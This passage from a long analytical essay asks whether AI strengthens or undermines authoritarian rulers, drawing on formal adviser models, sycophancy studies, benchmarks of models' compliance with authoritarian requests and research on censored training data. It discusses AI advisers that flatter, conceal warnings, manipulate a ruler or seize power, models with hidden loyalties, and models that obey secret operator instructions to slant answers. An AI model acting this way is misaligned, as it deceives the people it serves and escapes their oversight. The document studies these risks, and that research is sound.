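Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between accusing too many people and missing too many opponents, a cycle they call threshold whiplash. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that a government starts with a low threshold for accusing people, accuses too many and provokes a backlash. It then raises the threshold and misses real opponents, including people who became opponents because they were falsely accused. The article adds that governments tighten control again around politically sensitive moments.

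Their main example is how China abandoned its zero-Covid policy. For nearly three years, local officials enforced strict lockdowns using health codes that marked each person green, yellow or red. A change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home. The system quarantined some people without a clear explanation or a workable appeal, and officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to keep bank customers from protesting. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The following month, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, Beijing announced the most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

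The sequence fits threshold whiplash, but it has other possible explanations. Omicron spread so easily that the policy required enormous lockdowns, and Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain. The codes were meant to measure infection risk, not disloyalty. Lockdowns must also have angered many people whose codes were correct, so the protests are poor evidence of a backlash against false alarms in particular. A single reversal also can't show that the cycle repeats.

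The episode better supports the argument about outside correction. Before the protests, Farrell and colleagues wrote that zero-Covid was still succeeding by its one crude measure, low infections, while people went hungry and the economy was in a shambles. The infection figures could not measure how angry people were. The government changed course soon after crowds showed that anger in the streets.

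### Rulers who can live with the errors

A ruler may not care much about punishing innocent people. In the city of a million, the 99% test flags 101 innocent people for each threat it catches. The ruler will still want to detain everyone on the list if he thinks that leaving one threat at large would hurt him more than 101 wrongful detentions, as someone who fears assassination might well think. He could also limit the damage from wrongful accusations by using milder measures, such as travel bans. But Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that authoritarian rule depends on people's belief that the state will leave them alone if they comply. If the police punish obedient people too, people have less reason to obey.

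When surveillance failed in Iran, the government relied on force. After the protests that began in 2022, it installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules, but women kept defying the rules. In January 2026, millions of people across all 31 provinces joined what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest protests since 1979. They write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that it may have killed more than 30,000 people. Estimates of the death toll range from about 6,500 to more than 36,000. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province and arbitrarily detained tens of thousands, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

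Iran's authorities also imposed a near-total internet shutdown from 8 January, which hid the scale of the violence, according to the UN mission's findings reported in Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown*. Such a shutdown also deprives the government of most of the online messages its own monitoring software could have used.

The hijab cameras looked for something visible, so their failure does not test whether AI can find hidden opponents. But the case shows that even if AI deceives its rulers, a badly informed government can survive if its forces are willing to shoot. They may not be willing, since a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey, as Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*. The killings also did not end the unrest in Iran, where protests began again in November 2026.

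### What a ruler should want, and why he may refuse it

If these arguments are right, a ruler should want an AI that reports its uncertainty accurately. When it gives each of a thousand people a 10% chance of being a threat, about a hundred of them should turn out to be threats. A list of 10,098 names for the police should include a note that about 99 in every 100 people on it are harmless.

The police cannot check such percentages by looking only at the people they arrest. They would have to investigate some people at random, including people the software had cleared, and leave some of the flagged people alone to see whether they did anything. Judges would have to be free to acquit, and pollsters and journalists free to report that a policy was unpopular when the software had rated it popular.

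Each of these checks is dangerous to a dictator. A court that can free a wrongly accused man can also free a real plotter, and a newspaper that corrects the ruler's view of public opinion also shows his opponents how many of them there are. Publishing the software's error rates would expose the panopticon bluff. Foreign critics might be feeding him false information on purpose. Farrell and colleagues consider the idea of the United States corrupting autocracies' administrative data or planting misinformation on their social media, but reject it as too dangerous.

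A ruler could avoid some of these risks by keeping the checks secret, with private polls and a small team that audits the software and reports only to him. The team would have to be competent enough to find the mistakes and secure enough to report them. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models why he may not appoint such people. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises the stakes for him later, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. That makes a bad decision more likely, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to prevent it. A ruler who has already repressed many people would therefore probably choose auditors he trusts, even if they were not competent enough to find the software's mistakes.

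## The case that AI becomes a subordinate the ruler cannot trust

A ruler with good data and honest auditors would still have to trust the system that reports to him. In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its human masters, but he abandoned that assumption in his book *Nexus* (2024). He now describes AI as an agent that makes its own decisions, unlike a printing press or an atom bomb. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens. He argues that a dictator who brings AI into the palace acquires a subordinate far more powerful than himself and has no chance of controlling it.

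Harari thinks that dictatorships are much more exposed to this danger than democracies. An AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, he says in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only one person, who is probably paranoid already. In a passage from *Nexus* reposted by Newwz Space, he warns of an AI "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". The emperor withdrew to Capri, and Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the news that reached him there. An AI that summarised a ruler's reports and drafted his options could reach a similar position without plotting, and it would be making most of the decision if he only ever picked from its list.

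Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed. According to the ancient historian Josephus, a letter from the emperor's sister-in-law had warned him of a plot. He was saved by a source of information that Sejanus did not control, and a modern ruler could keep such sources too. He could also set up institutions to supervise the AI, but SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* notes that these might limit his own power.

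Harari also worries about chatbots that talk to the public. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of thought and speech and prohibits censorship, but few Russians take these guarantees literally. A chatbot instructed to uphold Russian law and values might take them literally and criticise the government for breaking them, and the police could not frighten it into silence.

This problem looks easier to solve than the first. Developers can use post-training to teach a model which of the state's promises to ignore, and add a filter to catch its mistakes. The drawback for the regime is that this training creates a record of how far the state's practice differs from its promises. Human officials learn the unwritten rules by watching what happens to colleagues who break them, but AI developers have to turn those rules into instructions and graded examples.

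### Why able advisers are dangerous

Rulers had trouble with clever subordinates long before AI. The loyalty–competence trade-off is the idea that able subordinates are more dangerous to a ruler, so insecure rulers choose loyal but mediocre ones. According to Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin produced the first formal model of this trade-off in a paper on dictators and their viziers. They use a similar model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*

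The ruler is sometimes in danger but cannot tell when. He can take burdensome precautions, which always keep him in power, or carry on as normal, which avoids that burden but brings him down if he is in danger. He hires an adviser who sees a sign of whether there is danger, and the adviser's competence is the probability that the sign is right.

An adviser who sees a warning can report it and collect his wage, w. Or he can tell the ruler that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler then falls and the opposition rewards the adviser. If the warning was false, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment, s. The adviser lies if the opposition's reward is greater than

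w + (w + s)(1 − P) / P

P is the adviser's confidence, after seeing a warning, that the ruler is in danger. An incompetent adviser cannot be confident, so he needs an enormous reward to risk being punished for betrayal. A competent one knows the ruler will probably not be around to punish him.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the ruler is in danger 20% of the time, and the punishment is nine times as bad as the wage is good. The opposition's reward averages five times the wage and follows an exponential distribution, so small rewards are more common than large ones.

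| Adviser's accuracy | Smallest reward that turns him | Chance the ruler falls | Chance the ruler pays for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.7 times his wage | 8% | 44% |
| 80% | 11 times | 6% | 28% |
| 90% | 5.4 times | 8% | 17% |
| 99% | 1.4 times | 15% | 5% |

With no adviser and no precautions, the ruler would fall 20% of the time, so the 99% adviser protects him only slightly. The safest choice is an adviser who is right roughly 78% of the time. A more accurate adviser saves the ruler money on unnecessary precautions, so a ruler who could retire peacefully might prefer one. A ruler who expects his successor to execute him will care much more about survival and will choose a less accurate adviser.

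In the model, repression leads to bad advice. A ruler who has executed a defeated rival gets a reputation for it, and a rival who later overthrows him will usually execute him too. Losing power is then permanently more dangerous for him, so he appoints advisers who know too little to betray him or to stop him making a disastrous decision.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* reports that Vladimir Putin gave high posts to low-ranking security officers and as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that before the 2022 invasion he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support it. The paper attributes such disasters to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, and does not claim that anyone committed treason. These cases are therefore better evidence for the prediction that repressive rulers end up with poor advisers than for the explanation that the rulers feared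 betrayal. Vanity would also lead a ruler to dismiss anyone who disagreed with him.

### How an AI differs from a vizier

An AI adviser could free such a ruler from having to choose between competence and loyalty. If it were 99% accurate and had nothing to gain from his fall, his chance of losing power in the example would drop to 0.2%. The most repressive rulers would have the strongest reason to want one because they have the most to lose.

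The benefit depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. It draws no salary and has no prospect of a post in the next government, but its developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests, such as helping to rig an election. For the ruler, these refusals could be as troublesome as an adviser's sympathy for the opposition. Harari fears that AI will go further and take power for itself, which the model cannot confirm or rule out.

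Threats cannot restrain an AI that wants something other than what the ruler wants. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it, "You can't send an AI to the gulag." Fear can keep a half-loyal minister in line, but in the formula, an adviser with no wage to lose and no punishment to fear will lie for any reward, however small. An AI with even a slight preference for the ruler's fall would therefore conceal every warning it saw, making it no safer for the ruler than a hostile one.

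The ruler can at least inspect an AI more thoroughly than he can inspect a minister. His staff can give the AI an invented crisis, ask it the same question a thousand times and keep every answer, which no minister would tolerate. But they need to be sure they are testing the system he actually uses. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), whose *AuAu* benchmark measures authoritarian tendencies in language models, point out that a company could provide one model to people who look like auditors and a different one to everybody else, though they found no evidence that any company does this.

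An AI is easier to replace than a minister with friends in the army, at least at first. But once the police, the ministries and perhaps the military command all depend on one model, removing it could bring the government to a halt. Copies of the model would also share its faults, so two copies will probably make the same mistake and appear to confirm it, whereas rival ministers may expose each other's lies.

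Gehlbach describes newer work, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the adviser may seize power himself, as Harari imagines an AI doing. Whether a ruler should hire an able deputy then depends on how able the ruler is. Kemal Atatürk was able enough to risk having a brilliant one, İsmet İnönü. Stalin had Molotov, who was neither a fool nor a brilliant strategist like Trotsky. Idi Amin of Uganda, too incompetent to be sure of winning a contest for power, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Gehlbach does not discuss AI, but the same reasoning suggests that if an AI wanted power and was much more capable than any human, even a ruler as able as Atatürk should do without it.

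### Trusting the people who run it

Even if an AI has no ambitions, the people who train, update and run it may. An engineer might be able to read the AI's reports before the ruler does, and change them. If the AI is 99% accurate, that engineer is as well informed as the 99% adviser in the table, and a reward of 1.4 times his wage would be enough to make him betray the ruler. The ruler would then have the same problem with the engineer that he had with his advisers. He could prevent anyone who can change the reports from reading them, but he would need someone competent to build that safeguard and check that it works.

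The head of the company that makes the AI is in an even stronger position. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, 2026) points out that if he can change the model at will, he may gain tremendous power, and outsiders could not detect it by questioning the public version. Hall adds in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the chief executive of a leading AI company, or a powerful government official, will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. A system may therefore stay loyal to a dictator only as long as whoever controls it does. Most autocracies have no company that makes leading models, so that person may well be a foreigner.

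The opposite prospect is an AI that does obey one leader. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the need for human cooperation, which Amodei sees as a limit on repression, has also been an important protection against coups. That protection would disappear if soldiers and officials were replaced by AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law.

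The report's main concern is that a small group could seize power in this way, including in a democracy. The same technology would leave an established dictator with much less to fear from his generals if the machines were loyal to him. But the report also covers hidden loyalties, and a ruler who had replaced his human guards with machines would have no protection if those machines secretly served his security chief.

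### An adviser that tries to please

An AI can mislead a ruler even if nobody has tampered with it and it is not trying to take his power. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than the person it advises, and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what that person would like to believe.

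A ruler can only partly correct for flattery by discounting it. Suppose his true support is equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. If an adviser always adds 15 points, the ruler can subtract 15 to get the true figure. But another adviser might report 70% in the three worse cases and 80% in the best one. A shrewd ruler who hears "70%" will work out that his support is 20%, 40% or 60%, which averages 40%. That estimate is right on average, but he cannot tell whether he is about to be overthrown (20%) or has a comfortable majority (60%).

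In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated users likewise filter out the predictable part of the distortion, but they still learn less because the AI's answers vary less with the facts. Greater sophistication may even make the AI's messages less informative, although the user interprets them better. Users who underestimate how much the AI adjusts its answers to please them are worse off, because they mistake those adjustments for information.

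Two other results suggest that rulers would get particularly poor advice. Better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted answers, so a ruler who consults the AI because nobody else tells him the truth would get worse ones. The distortion also does the most harm when what a person wants to be true differs from what he already believes, and less when the two coincide, contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber. It would therefore be especially harmful to a dictator who wants to be popular but suspects that he isn't. Egorov and Sonin write about individuals who seek political advice, though, so applying their results to heads of state is an inference.

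The model also implies a way to detect flattery without knowing the truth. Researchers can separately vary what a user says he hopes for and what he says he believes, and measure how the AI's answers change. A ruler's staff could do this in secret by asking about the same land reform twice, first posing as an official who hoped it had worked and then as one who hoped it had failed. This check poses little danger to the regime, unlike the free courts and newspapers that could correct a surveillance system. But it would only show whether the AI was changing its answers to please the person asking. If the AI's data were false, it could give both officials the same wrong answer.

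### How much chatbots flatter people now

Sycophancy of this kind is common in current models. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Science* that when people ask for personal advice, models endorse what they did 49% more often than human respondents do. An earlier version, Cheng (2025), covered 11 leading models and two experiments with 1,604 participants. After discussing a real quarrel with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

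Flattery can apparently mislead careful reasoners too. According to the United Nations University article *the echo chamber in your pocket*, Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues modelled a user who updates his beliefs perfectly in response to evidence, and concluded that a sycophantic chatbot could still lead him into delusion.

But flattering advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave people 30 decision problems and asked which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some talked to an ordinary AI, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary AI framed its advice to suit people's initial leanings, but it still made their choices less extreme on average. This moderating effect was statistically significant, by a fairly loose standard, in 10 of the 30 tasks, while the AI made choices significantly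 more extreme in only one. Extra sycophancy weakened the moderating effect. The study also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time, and that participants did not prefer more flattery.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people like being flattered, possibly because hearing that you have wronged a friend hurts more than hearing that you have misjudged a decision problem. A ruler asks about both personal relationships and decisions, so an AI might give him sound advice on grain prices and still encourage his suspicion that a popular general is plotting against him.

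Neither experiment involved anyone who could punish the people who supply the AI, and that power is probably the most important difference between a dictator and an ordinary user. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot gets roughly the same model as millions of others, but a ruler's staff would choose and adjust his, and they might expect to be blamed if it told him that his war was going badly. They could easily make it more sycophantic than any model in these studies. Rulers have long experience with flatterers, though, and some may be harder to fool than the participants were.

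### Will AI help a would-be autocrat?

Hall, who writes about AI and political power, tested whether models resist requests that would help someone gain undue control over others. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the persecution of critics. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or a 5 as resistance.

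Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. DeepSeek agreed, for example, to design a "Civic Responsibility Score" that would reward citizens for sharing government content and penalise them for joining unauthorised protests. All five models complied more often when the requests were less direct. They nearly always complied at the hardest of six levels, where the request looked harmless and the model had to recognise its purpose from the context.

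One of Gemini's failures involved a request for a system that would give honest answers to executives and manipulated ones to ordinary users. An autocrat who hoped to stay informed while misleading the public would want something close to this, with the government in place of the executives.

According to Free Systems, Anthropic has since used Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.8. Hall welcomes this, but wants new scenarios that stay secret, because a model that has trained on a test may do well on it without behaving better elsewhere. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. It claims that the market is splitting into smart models that refuse and obedient ones that can barely write code.

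Models refuse instructions because developers train them to, and there is no reason a very capable model must refuse. A government that can afford to develop its own model can leave that training out. The loyalty–competence trade-off that autocrats face with ministers therefore extends to AI mainly when they have to use other people's models.

*AuAu* tested a wider range of models, 17 from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, though four were versions of one small American model at different stages of training. It used psychologists' questionnaires for measuring authoritarian attitudes in people, 120 scenarios in which the model had to choose what to do, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects. The models often agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but endorsed authoritarian views in less than 8% of the writing tasks.

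A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian the model was. The American Grok 4.1, the European EuroLLM and the Russian GigaChat stood out. But all the prompts were in English and only two of the models were Chinese, so this result is weak evidence of how Chinese models answer Chinese users. The questions also measured general attitudes, such as deference to authority, so a model might score low on them and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

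Einwiller and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models to promote authoritarian views secretly. A chatbot's operator can give this kind of instruction without users seeing it. Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian, and the effect on realistic tasks was very large. Of the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright, and the Russian YandexGPT 5 answered as before. The researchers do not know why YandexGPT was unaffected. It may have had some resistance to authoritarian requests, or it may have been bad at following this kind of instruction.

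A short instruction was enough to enlist most of the models, which might encourage an autocrat, but the models were obeying whoever wrote the instruction. In an autocrat's government, that would probably be a member of his staff. A model that accepts secret orders to slant what it tells the public might also accept them to slant what it tells the ruler, although neither test covered this. To be safe, he would want an AI that obeyed him and refused such orders from everyone else, including his security chief. Someone else would have to build it, and he would have to take that person's word that it worked.

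## Whether AI trained on censored speech can detect discontent

Even a perfectly loyal AI can tell a ruler only what it has learned, and it learns largely from people who are afraid of him. Amodei expects AI to find hidden critics anyway, while Farrell and colleagues expect it to repeat what people pretend to believe. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by hiding some opinions from a program and seeing what it then gets wrong.

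The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes people censor themselves, so AI trained on their words learns little about real discontent. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

Reading more posts may not help a program detect discontent that people hide. In two hypothetical towns, everyone posts one opinion of the government. In Northtown, 40% of people are discontented, but nine in ten of them post praise. In Southtown, only 10% are discontented, and six in ten of them post praise. In both towns, 4% of the posts are critical. A program that sampled 1,000 posts from either town would estimate the critical share at about 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. With a million posts, the margin would shrink to 0.04 points, but the estimate still would not show which town had more discontented people.

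An AI might be able to detect insincere praise by its stiffer tone, but it would need to train on examples from people whose real opinions were known, and repression makes those examples scarce.

### Yang's experiment

Yang tested the idea on about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, which describes a 2023 version of the study, explains that the posts came from the start of the Covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor some of the discussion about it. Yang could therefore treat them as a fairly frank record of opinion. He also used a Chinese social media company's sensitivity model to identify which of these posts the company would now block.

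Yang then simulated repression by having people withhold or falsify the opinions that the company's model would have blocked. The more repressive the simulated regime, the more they hid. An AI trained on the resulting posts had to decide what to censor. He also simulated a crisis in which people stopped holding back, which exposed the AI to opinions that were rare in its training data.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased, and its accuracy fell further in the crisis. Adding more posts from the censored Chinese internet made almost no difference, according to Farrell. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal, although Pluralistic reports that the AI remained far less accurate than one trained on the full set of frank posts. Yang's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and Farrell describes their size only as "negligible" or "significant",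 so it is hard to say how many posts a real censor would miss.

The result for crises matters most to a ruler, because the AI gets worse just as people write more of what he fears. Suppose that on an ordinary day people write 1,000 posts that the government would want to block, and the AI catches 90% of them, missing 100. In a crisis they write 10,000, and half of these are unlike anything in its training. If the AI still catches 90% of the familiar posts but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, it misses 4,500. The share it catches falls from 90% to 55%, and the number it misses is 45 times as high.

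The experiment may understate the problem. Weibo's users had lived with censorship for years before the pandemic, so even the frank posts leave out whatever nobody dared to write. The experiment also treated the output of the company's model as correct, so the AI was not penalised for missing a new joke about Xi Jinping if the company's model had missed it too.

The simulated crisis assumes that people suddenly say what they really think. A reader commenting on Farrell's article objected that this assumption is not generally accepted. Kuran's theory gives the objection some support, since people who exaggerated their loyalty when the government looked strong may exaggerate their opposition once it looks weak.

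Yang argues in his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, that authoritarian politics can both increase and limit AI's value for repression.

### Finding forbidden posts is not measuring opinion

Yang's abstract reports how accurately the AI censored posts. Pluralistic goes further and says that the AI's summaries of public sentiment were also at their worst in a crisis. An AI could censor posts well but summarize sentiment badly, or the reverse.

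*A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025), from New York University, is an example of the first task. It used a sample of Weibo posts, each marked as censored or not, to train several programs to predict which posts censors would remove. The best was a version of BERT, an early language model, further trained on these posts. One of the two performance measures was ROC-AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen censored post a higher score than a randomly chosen uncensored one. A program could score 100% on this measure and still find the same 4% of critical posts in Northtown and Southtown.

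Such a program may not even learn to recognise opposition. In the 2011 study, Chinese censors removed posts about events with collective-action potential even when the posts defended the state. Software that copied those decisions perfectly would flag the government's supporters along with its critics. That would suit a ruler who wanted to prevent crowds from forming, but it would not tell him which of the people posting supported him. Talgatova (2026) points out in *Information Control in Autocracies* that a ruler needs to know about public preferences, grievances and support to deal with threats from below.

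Censorship can block a message without revealing what its sender thinks. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. The censorship could not show whether the sender hated Xi or merely found the conversation funny. It also prevented a reply from the colleague, which might have been more revealing.

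Law reports that AI has not replaced human censors. The software scans posts first, and people judge the ambiguous ones. He also cites the group InterSecLab, which analyzed leaked documents and found a similar arrangement in the surveillance and censorship systems that China exports. In those systems, analysts review the AI's alerts and adjust its sensitivity.

Law thinks censors still need people because users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. He is a Hong Kong democracy activist who wants to encourage dissidents, and his account of the data problem comes from academic research, so it does not independently confirm Yang's result. The continued use of human reviewers is better evidence that automated censorship has limits. But companies might keep reviewers even if the software were excellent, since the authorities may punish them for a single serious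 mistake.

### Borrowing from freer countries

A government that lacks examples of frank speech at home can collect them abroad. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe data flowing in two directions. Writing from democracies improves the AI that authoritarian states use for repression, while censorship and propaganda influence AI developed in democracies. A reader of Farrell's article compared the first flow to an old joke in which communism spreads to every country except Finland, which is left capitalist so that the Soviets can still find out what things should cost.

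The second flow is large because authoritarian states control so much of the writing in some languages. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) reports that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China. Baidu Baike, a government-backed encyclopedia, had over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) examined how censorship affects encyclopedia text that developers use to train language models. Several American models can reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, according to Fortune (2026). A ministry that consulted a foreign model for an outside view might therefore get some of its own propaganda back.

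Foreign data cannot fully replace what is missing at home. Farrell notes that Chinese speakers abroad do not have the same conversation that people in China would have without censorship. Law adds that the coded language on Weibo may not resemble anything on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to write or label examples often lack the cultural knowledge to decode it. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect their puns.

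The Twitter posts in Yang's experiment helped the AI recognise dissent, but they could not have shown how common dissent was in any particular province. People in China who get round the national firewall to post on Twitter probably differ a great deal from their neighbours who don't.

### What large language models change

Yang's current results already appeared in an abstract that Marginal Revolution posted in 2023. Language models have since become far more capable, and the leading ones are trained on an enormous range of writing from around the world before any censor uses them. Chinese systems can access some material that their users cannot see. Ablove (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepted the traffic between five major Chinese chatbot services and users' devices. The services sometimes sent forbidden material to the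 device before blocking it, including nearly complete answers as well as search results from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, whose websites China blocks.

A censor can also tell a language model in ordinary words what to look for, so the shortage of examples matters less. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset built for this purpose, which covered both open complaints and subtle criticism made through idioms. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher who examined it, said that a model trained on such instructions would make information control much more efficient and fine-grained. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, draws on procurement documents, job advertisements and tests of models to trace how the Chinese authorities use AI to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance.

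These sources are better evidence that the authorities want such tools than that the tools are accurate. Still, Yang's result is probably a poor guide to how well the best current models would censor. A model trained on satire from many countries has a fair chance of correctly interpreting a new sarcastic remark about a Chinese official, unless its developer has also trained it to avoid politics. Roberts raised that possibility with Truex and suggested that a government relying on such a model might undermine its own censorship.

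Better understanding of posts does not solve the problem of the two towns. A model that detected every hint in every post might identify some of the people who were pretending, but not those who had given no hint.

### Watching what people do

A ruler might learn more by watching people than by reading what they write. Praise is easy to type, but someone who wants to hide a trip to Beijing may have to leave his phone at home and pay for everything in cash. China's transport networks, payment systems and smart-city projects all supply data for surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how surveillance data feed predictive policing, which lets a state act against people before they have done anything.

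Roberts told Truex that the Chinese authorities collect data especially on people with a history of dissent and try to predict when they will act. *En China, la vigilancia social online es integral y constante* (Ong, 2026) likewise describes a state that tries to detect protest before it spreads, with help from companies and private individuals.

Truex wondered whether a shortage of dissidents to learn from might also weaken facial recognition. The shortage should not prevent the software from recognising a known activist, since that requires only photographs of the person. It is a more serious obstacle to predicting who will become an activist, because that requires examples of people who did.

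Data on behaviour can be enough for control, even if it is a poor guide to opinion, as with the facial-recognition purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied. The predictions also do not need to be very accurate. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many false accusations to avoid missing a real threat.

Estimating discontent from behaviour is harder, because people do the same things for different reasons. Suppose that in an ordinary month 2% of contented people and 6% of discontented people empty their bank accounts. If 2.4% of the population does so, a statistician can calculate that 10% of people are discontented. Then a rumour about the banks leads an extra 1% of each group to withdraw their money. The total rises to 3.4%, and the same calculation now gives 35%, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed. The statistician would also have had to learn the 2% and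 6% rates from people whose opinions he already knew.

Even people who hide their faces may not be discontented. Pan told Truex that on a recent visit to China, about 90% of the women she saw wore sun masks that showed only their eyes and mouths. She thought most wore them to protect their looks, but the masks also hid their faces from cameras.

Some discontent leaves hardly any trace for a machine to find. China's ethnic unity law, which took effect in mid-2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, question the common assumption that AI surveillance is ready to enforce it. A conversation over dinner produces no purchase or travel records, and may not involve a phone. To detect such conversations, the Communist Party still has its neighbourhood committees, local officials and community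 police stations, which PRIO describes as a dense human network that has long reached into everyday life.

### What people tell a chatbot

People may be franker with a chatbot than they are in public. Someone who would never post about unpaid wages might ask a chatbot how to recover them, and the government could infer from thousands of similar questions from one city that something was wrong there. Roberts told Truex that AI has concentrated information in a few companies, much as television once did, and that most people in China will use domestic models such as DeepSeek. The authorities would therefore need records from only a few companies to see such questions.

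There is little evidence on how much political information such records contain or whether any government uses them to measure opinion. A case involving private messages suggests that the advantage might not last. According to Law, the WeChat user whose joke about immortality disappeared described the incident on X, and another person tested the phrase and got the same result. Anyone who read their posts had reason to be more careful on WeChat afterwards.

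Chatbots can give similar warnings. Pan told Truex that she was using DeepSeek to find ticket prices and opening times for part of the Great Wall, and when the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the service deleted all of it. A user who sees this may not know whether anyone is watching, but learns that some subjects are risky.

The ruler wants the chatbot to cut some conversations short so that the public doesn't read forbidden answers, but he also wants people to keep typing so that he can learn what worries them. He could get more information from a chatbot that let users complain at length, provided that the police never visibly acted on what they wrote. An arrest based on a chatbot conversation might remove one critic but teach many other users to keep quiet. Wartime codebreakers face the same difficulty, since an enemy who sees his plans foiled too often will change his codes.

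### A test in an unforeseen crisis

The best test would be an unexpected crisis. Before it began, the system would need to have recorded an estimate of how many people in each province were unhappy, and about what. Analysts could then compare its estimates with what happened when people became less afraid to speak. A government could run this test in secret, and perhaps some have.

Researchers could run part of this test themselves. They would need a current model whose training ended before the crisis, and posts they had saved before censors could delete them, as King and colleagues did in 2011. The model would first have to identify which crisis posts censors later deleted. If it did this as accurately as in normal times, Yang's finding about crises would not apply to that model. The model would then have to estimate, using only posts from before the crisis, how many people opposed the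 policy that caused it.

Testing the second task requires a measure of people's honest opinions, which is difficult to get. *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing* (Guo and Kostka) documents an online survey experiment on digital surveillance with 4,507 participants in mainland China, including questions designed to reveal whether people were falsifying their attitudes. Similar surveys, carried out before a crisis, could provide the comparison. If the model's estimates matched them, including in the most repressive provinces, Amodei's prediction would look much more plausible. If the model found the forbidden posts but misestimated the number of opponents, the ruler could use it for censorship but couldn't rely on it to measure opinion.

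The 2022 protests against zero-Covid came too early to test today's models, but they suggest looking for cases where a government abandons a hated policy before people protest, as one that could measure anger accurately might sometimes do. Such cases would be weaker evidence than a saved prediction, because a ruler may know that people hate a policy and keep it anyway.

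## Whether officials and officers feed the systems honestly

Officials supply much of the data that a government's AI learns from. They record growth, complaints, infections and arrests, and their careers may depend on what the records show. Roberts told Truex that machines could make a government less dependent on people with their own incentives. That works only if those people cannot change the data the machines receive, and only if someone acts on what the machines find.

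### Growth figures and promotions

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, said that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked American diplomatic cable. He preferred electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans, and said with a smile that other statistics were "for reference only". He trusted the freight and loan figures because someone pays a fee on every tonne and interest on every loan.

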